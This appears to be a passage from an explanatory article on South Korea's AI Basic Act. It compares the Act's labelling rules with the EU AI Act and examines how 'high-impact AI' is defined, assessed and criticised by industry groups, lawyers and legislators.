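The popular claim is somewhat closer to European law. *EU, AI법 투명성 구체화* ("EU spells out transparency under its AI Act"; Kim Mi-jung, 2026) compares the Korean rules with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must put machine-readable marks in the text, images, video and audio that their systems generate or manipulate. Deployers, the businesses that use AI, must visibly disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that they publish without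 substantial human review.

Kang Ji-won, another lawyer at BKL, told Kim that under the EU's guidelines businesses must also label AI output in their films and advertisements when audiences see it. A studio that releases a film with realistic AI effects could therefore have to disclose them in the EU but not under South Korea's Act, at least as the ministry interprets it.

EU law does not require a visible label on everything either. Article 50 exempts providers from marking output when the AI only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied, and Kim Woo-young's bill uses almost the same test. But the EU does not let a provider choose between a visible label and a hidden one. Jung Won-jun, a researcher at the law firm Lee & Ko, told Kim that the technical mark and the notice to people cannot replace each other in the EU. A Korean company that puts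 only a logo on its cartoons would comply at home but would have to add a machine-readable mark before offering the same service in the EU.

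## What is high-impact AI, and why do companies call the definition vague?

Whether an AI system counts as high-impact under the Act depends on what people use it for and how badly it could affect them, while the labelling rules depend on what it produces. A chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores them could be covered by both, while an AI image generator would normally face only the labelling rules.

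Article 2(4) of the Act defines high-impact AI as AI that may significantly affect, or endanger, people's lives, physical safety or basic rights and that operates in a listed area. CSET's translation names ten areas:

- energy supply
- the production of drinking water
- the provision and use of health care
- medical devices, including digital ones
- nuclear materials and facilities
- the analysis of faces, fingerprints and other biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests
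- judgments or evaluations with a significant impact on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
- the main operations of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
- decisions by government and public bodies that affect the public, such as checks on who qualifies for a service
- the assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school

A final entry lets the government add areas by presidential decree.

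In an August 2026 column, *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* ("The unfamiliar name 'high-impact AI'"), Lee Keun-woo warns companies not to look for their own industry in this list. The areas describe where the AI is used, so a tool that screens job applicants for a car parts maker falls under hiring. The duties still fall on the company that sells the tool, because the ministry considers an employer a "user" if it merely uses the tool.

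### The two-step test

Under the ministry's guidelines, AI is high-impact only if it operates in a listed area and its effect is significant. Lee explains that a company judges significance by considering how severe and widespread the harm could be, how often it might occur, what would happen if the system malfunctioned, and how much people actually take part in the decision.

He illustrates the test with two tools used in hiring. One corrects typing errors in CVs, and the other scores and ranks applicants. The typing tool only helps the person who reads the CVs, so its effect is unlikely to be significant. The ranking tool in practice determines who is eliminated, so it is a strong candidate for high-impact AI.

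The seller of the ranking tool might reply that a recruiter always makes the final decision. Lee doubts this would help if the recruiter simply copies the ranking. A screen with only an "approve" button could even count against the company, because it leaves a record that the human review was a formality.

Many real products fall between these two. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* ("How far does high-impact AI extend?"), reports a talk by Kang Ji-won, the BKL lawyer, about tools whose scores staff consult before they decide. Kang says that someone must then determine how much the score influenced the result, and she wants clearer criteria for this. This is difficult for a software vendor because it has to classify its tool before selling it, and one customer may follow every score while another ignores them.

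### Assessing one's own system

Article 33 requires an operator to examine whether its AI is high-impact before it provides the product or service. If a company concludes that its AI is not high-impact, Lee advises it to record which areas it checked and why it thought the effect was insignificant, because otherwise it cannot prove that it made the assessment.

An operator that is still unsure can ask the ministry for confirmation by applying online with a description of the product and an outline of the training data. The ministry instructs companies to finish their own assessment first and apply only if they need more certainty. Its help desk gives free advice but does not rule on whether a system qualifies as high-impact.

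A company that asks the minister whether its AI is high-impact can wait months for a final answer. According to CCIA (2025), the draft decree of September 2025 gave the minister 30 days to reply, with a 30-day extension for complex cases. A company that disagreed could request a second examination within ten days, which could take another 30 days. CCIA asked for a faster procedure, perhaps 15 days, for systems that were unlikely to qualify. Alternatively, it proposed a "safe harbour" for companies that launch while they wait, which would shield them from liability for that period if they had reasonably judged their AI not to be high-impact. That would be fair to a company that had assessed its system honestly, but people affected by the system's decisions in the meantime would go without the Act's protections.

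Once an operator knows that its AI is high-impact, Article 34 requires it to:

- draw up and run a plan for managing risks
- prepare to explain the main criteria behind the system's final results and give an overview of its training data
- set up measures to protect users
- have people oversee the system
- keep documents showing what it did to make the system safe and reliable

The operator must also publish the main points of these measures, with contact details for whoever supervises the system, and tell users in advance that the product uses high-impact AI. Lee advises companies that buy AI from a developer to get a contractual right to the developer's assessment and its supporting documents.

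In its December 2025 comments on the draft decree, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, lists the provisions that the ministry can investigate. The list includes Article 34 but not Article 33, so skipping the Article 33 assessment does not seem to be a ground for investigation by itself. A company faces a greater risk if it wrongly decides that its AI is not high-impact, because it would then unknowingly neglect its Article 34 duties.

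### No threshold for a "significant" effect

The Act does not specify how large an effect must be to count as significant. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told Cho Byeo-ri that the answer can depend on one's point of view.

A numerical threshold would be difficult to write because there is no common unit for measuring the harm from a wrongly refused loan and a failure at a waterworks. Many laws use words like "significant" or "reasonable" and leave courts to interpret them case by case, but the Act is too new for court rulings to give companies much guidance.

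CCIA fears that a general-purpose AI system with many harmless uses could count as high-impact because someone might use it in a sensitive setting, and it wants the category limited to systems intended for such settings. BSA asks the ministry to apply the duties to complete systems, not the models inside them, because one model can support thousands of different uses. The definition already partly addresses these concerns, since it covers only AI used in a listed area. But a model developer can't always know what its customers will build, so an explicit rule would still be useful.

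ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, extends the complaint to the Act's definition of an "AI system". Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) argues that the definition is so broad that it could cover a statistical model in a spreadsheet. ITIF would limit the term to machine-learning systems whose parameters the provider or user does not know. This would exempt much ordinary software, but also simple scoring formulas, which can lead to loan refusals as unfair as those based on a neural network.

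ITIF also wants lawmakers to replace the self-assessments and paperwork of Articles 33 to 35 with standards for measurable results, which each ministry would set for AI in its field. That might produce better evidence of whether a system works safely, but the argument over classification would continue because someone would still have to decide which systems must meet the standards.

### "Such as" hiring and lending

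Most of the listed areas are fairly clearly defined, but the clause on hiring and loans is open-ended because it gives them only as examples of judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations. Lee considers it the broadest clause and thinks it could also cover staff appraisals, promotions and insurance underwriting.

Kang raises much the same doubts about insurance pricing, automated investing and personnel work other than hiring. She asks that the law specify the tasks it covers, so that a company can predict whether it is affected. She does not argue that all three areas should be high-impact.

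The clause also blurs the two steps of the ministry's test. A waterworks can tell at once that its control system works in a listed area. But to find out whether its pricing system does, an insurer must decide whether the system has a "significant impact" on customers' rights, and then consider significance again in the second step.

### Criteria outside binding law

Most of the factors for judging significance are in the ministry's non-binding guidelines. Sun argues that rules that determine whether a legal duty applies should be in the Act or a binding decree, where companies can rely on them. Park Ji-yeon, Kang's colleague at BKL, also wants the main criteria in binding law but would leave individual agencies some room for judgment.

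Their proposal has a drawback, because AI changes quickly and the government can revise guidelines much faster than the Assembly can amend an Act. Park's version handles this fairly well. Binding law could say, for instance, whether insurance pricing counts as high-impact, and guidelines could give examples.

Some of the detailed rules were also late. The ministry published a draft notice on the duties of high-impact AI operators in March 2026 but had not issued the final version by 29 October. Park Dong-hae (2026) reports this in the Busan Ilbo article *사내용 AI까지 규제?* ("Rules even for in-house AI?"), which describes 19 changes the Federation of Korean Industries (FKI), a business lobby, requested from the ministry. Companies therefore had duties under Article 34 for nine months without the final rules on how to fulfil them.

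### Tools for internal use

FKI put in-house AI at the top of its list. Many companies now build AI for their own staff and share it with affiliates, and FKI says the law has no clear test for whether this makes them operators. Each affiliate in a corporate group is a separate legal entity, so a holding company that shares a tool with its subsidiaries may seem to be providing AI to others.

FKI asks the ministry to treat these tools differently from commercial services and to count sharing within a group as internal use if the companies meet security requirements. The request covers only tools that are not high-impact, so it would help a shared assistant that summarises meetings but probably not a shared system that ranks job applicants.

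FKI also wants the company that turns a general office tool into a high-impact service, not the tool's original developer, to manage the risks. It objects to publishing the Article 34 measures for high-impact AI because, it says, much of the content is core technical information. Instead, it wants developers to be required to give this material to the businesses that build on their systems. Developers currently only have to make an effort to do so. The change would help those businesses, but the public would learn less about the systems used to judge them.

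The guidelines exclude AI used as a research and development tool from the high-impact category, but FKI says it is hard for drug companies to tell whether this covers software that searches for new drug candidates or predicts toxicity. It wants the guidelines to list toxicity prediction before clinical trials as an example of AI that is not high-impact. This is probably the easiest of its requests to grant, because adding an example would settle the question without changing the Act.

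### What the help desk figures can show

The ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, and 117 of them, about a quarter, were about whether a system was high-impact. According to Cho, only transparency drew more enquiries, with 212.

The figures support the claim that companies find the category hard to apply, and Edaily reported in July that industry was still raising the criteria as an issue six months after the Act took effect. The figures do not show how many companies are confused, since one company can ask several times and another may misclassify its system without asking. They also do not show that the definition is at fault, because any new law produces questions and some of the 117 may have had simple answers.

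Fewer companies asked about high-impact AI than about labelling, but that doesn't show that high-impact AI is clearer. Far more businesses probably offer generative AI than sell software for loan assessments or nuclear plants, so the 117 enquiries about high-impact AI could represent a larger share of those affected.

### Is the category too narrow?

Some lawmakers think the list leaves out people who need protection. Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other Assembly members have proposed adding AI that significantly influences decisions about job placement, the allocation of work and personnel management. Ahn Se-jun reports that the bill responds to concerns that such systems may control workers too tightly and threaten their job security and working conditions. It would protect formal employees and other people who provide labour.

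The bill concerns the gap that companies complain about. The current clause names hiring but not decisions about workers after they are hired. An AI system that recommends whom to promote may already fall under the clause's "such as" wording. One that assigns shifts or deliveries is harder to include, because it need not evaluate anyone's rights, even if it determines how much a person earns. Naming these uses would make the category broader and more predictable, but it would do little to bind employers that only use such software, because they would still count as users.

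Kang describes a similar gap in lending. Suppose a bank builds its own AI to assess loan applications. The bank provides customers with loans and uses the AI only internally, so it could argue that it is not an operator and need not tell applicants about the AI. Applicants who don't know that AI was involved would find it hard to challenge the result. Kang says the wording leaves room for this argument, not that the law exempts the bank, and she wants the government to close the gap. Her proposal is compatible with FKI's, which would relieve in-house tools only if they were not high-impact.

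Other criticism concerns what happens after harm occurs. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, says the Act deals too little with compensation and with how developers and service operators should share responsibility. He thinks this matters more as AI agents carry out tasks in many quick steps, which makes it difficult to find where something went wrong. But he wants the government to study the likely effects of any new rule before adopting it.

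Speakers at a September meeting of administrative-law scholars called for public bodies to make decisions using AI whose reasoning officials can explain and whose decisions people can contest, according to Park Jong-jin of the Electronic Times. The broadcasting and communications regulator plans a separate law to protect users of online AI services. Park Jun-ho, also of the Electronic Times, reports that the law would let people refuse AI and demand explanations. The regulator intends the protection to apply even when the AI is not high-impact, which would make the definition of high-impact AI less important for consumers.

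### The ministry's response

The ministry has so far preferred light enforcement to a quick change in the definition. BSA quotes a 2025 government document as saying that a grace period for fines would have practically the same effect as suspending the rules. BSA disagreed because the ministry could still inspect companies and issue orders. The grace period the ministry later announced generally defers inspections and orders too, which addresses much of BSA's objection but doesn't help companies decide whether their products are high-impact.

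The ministry is also revising the guidelines that contain the criteria. Seoul Shinmun reported in September 2026 that the ministry aimed to finish in January 2027 and would publish the new guidelines by the middle of that year at the latest, to reduce confusion in fields such as medicine and transport. Routine enforcement could begin on 22 January 2027, so if the revision slips and the ministry does not extend the grace period, companies could face investigations under criteria that the ministry thinks need work. Even clear guidelines would not satisfy Sun or Park Ji-yeon, who want the criteria in binding law.

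Changes to the law itself may take longer. A study group that the ministry set up in March 2026 met 49 times to prepare reforms, and the ministry scheduled a public hearing on them for December. By 5 December, the press had reported no outcome. According to Hong Ji-hu, the main aim of the reforms is to reorganise the rules on whom the Act binds, which could settle the status of in-house tools and of the bank that builds its own loan software. The ministry plans safety guidelines for AI agents but no legislation yet. Cho reported that Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, promised in November that ministries would follow a common direction centred on the Act when they write their own AI laws.
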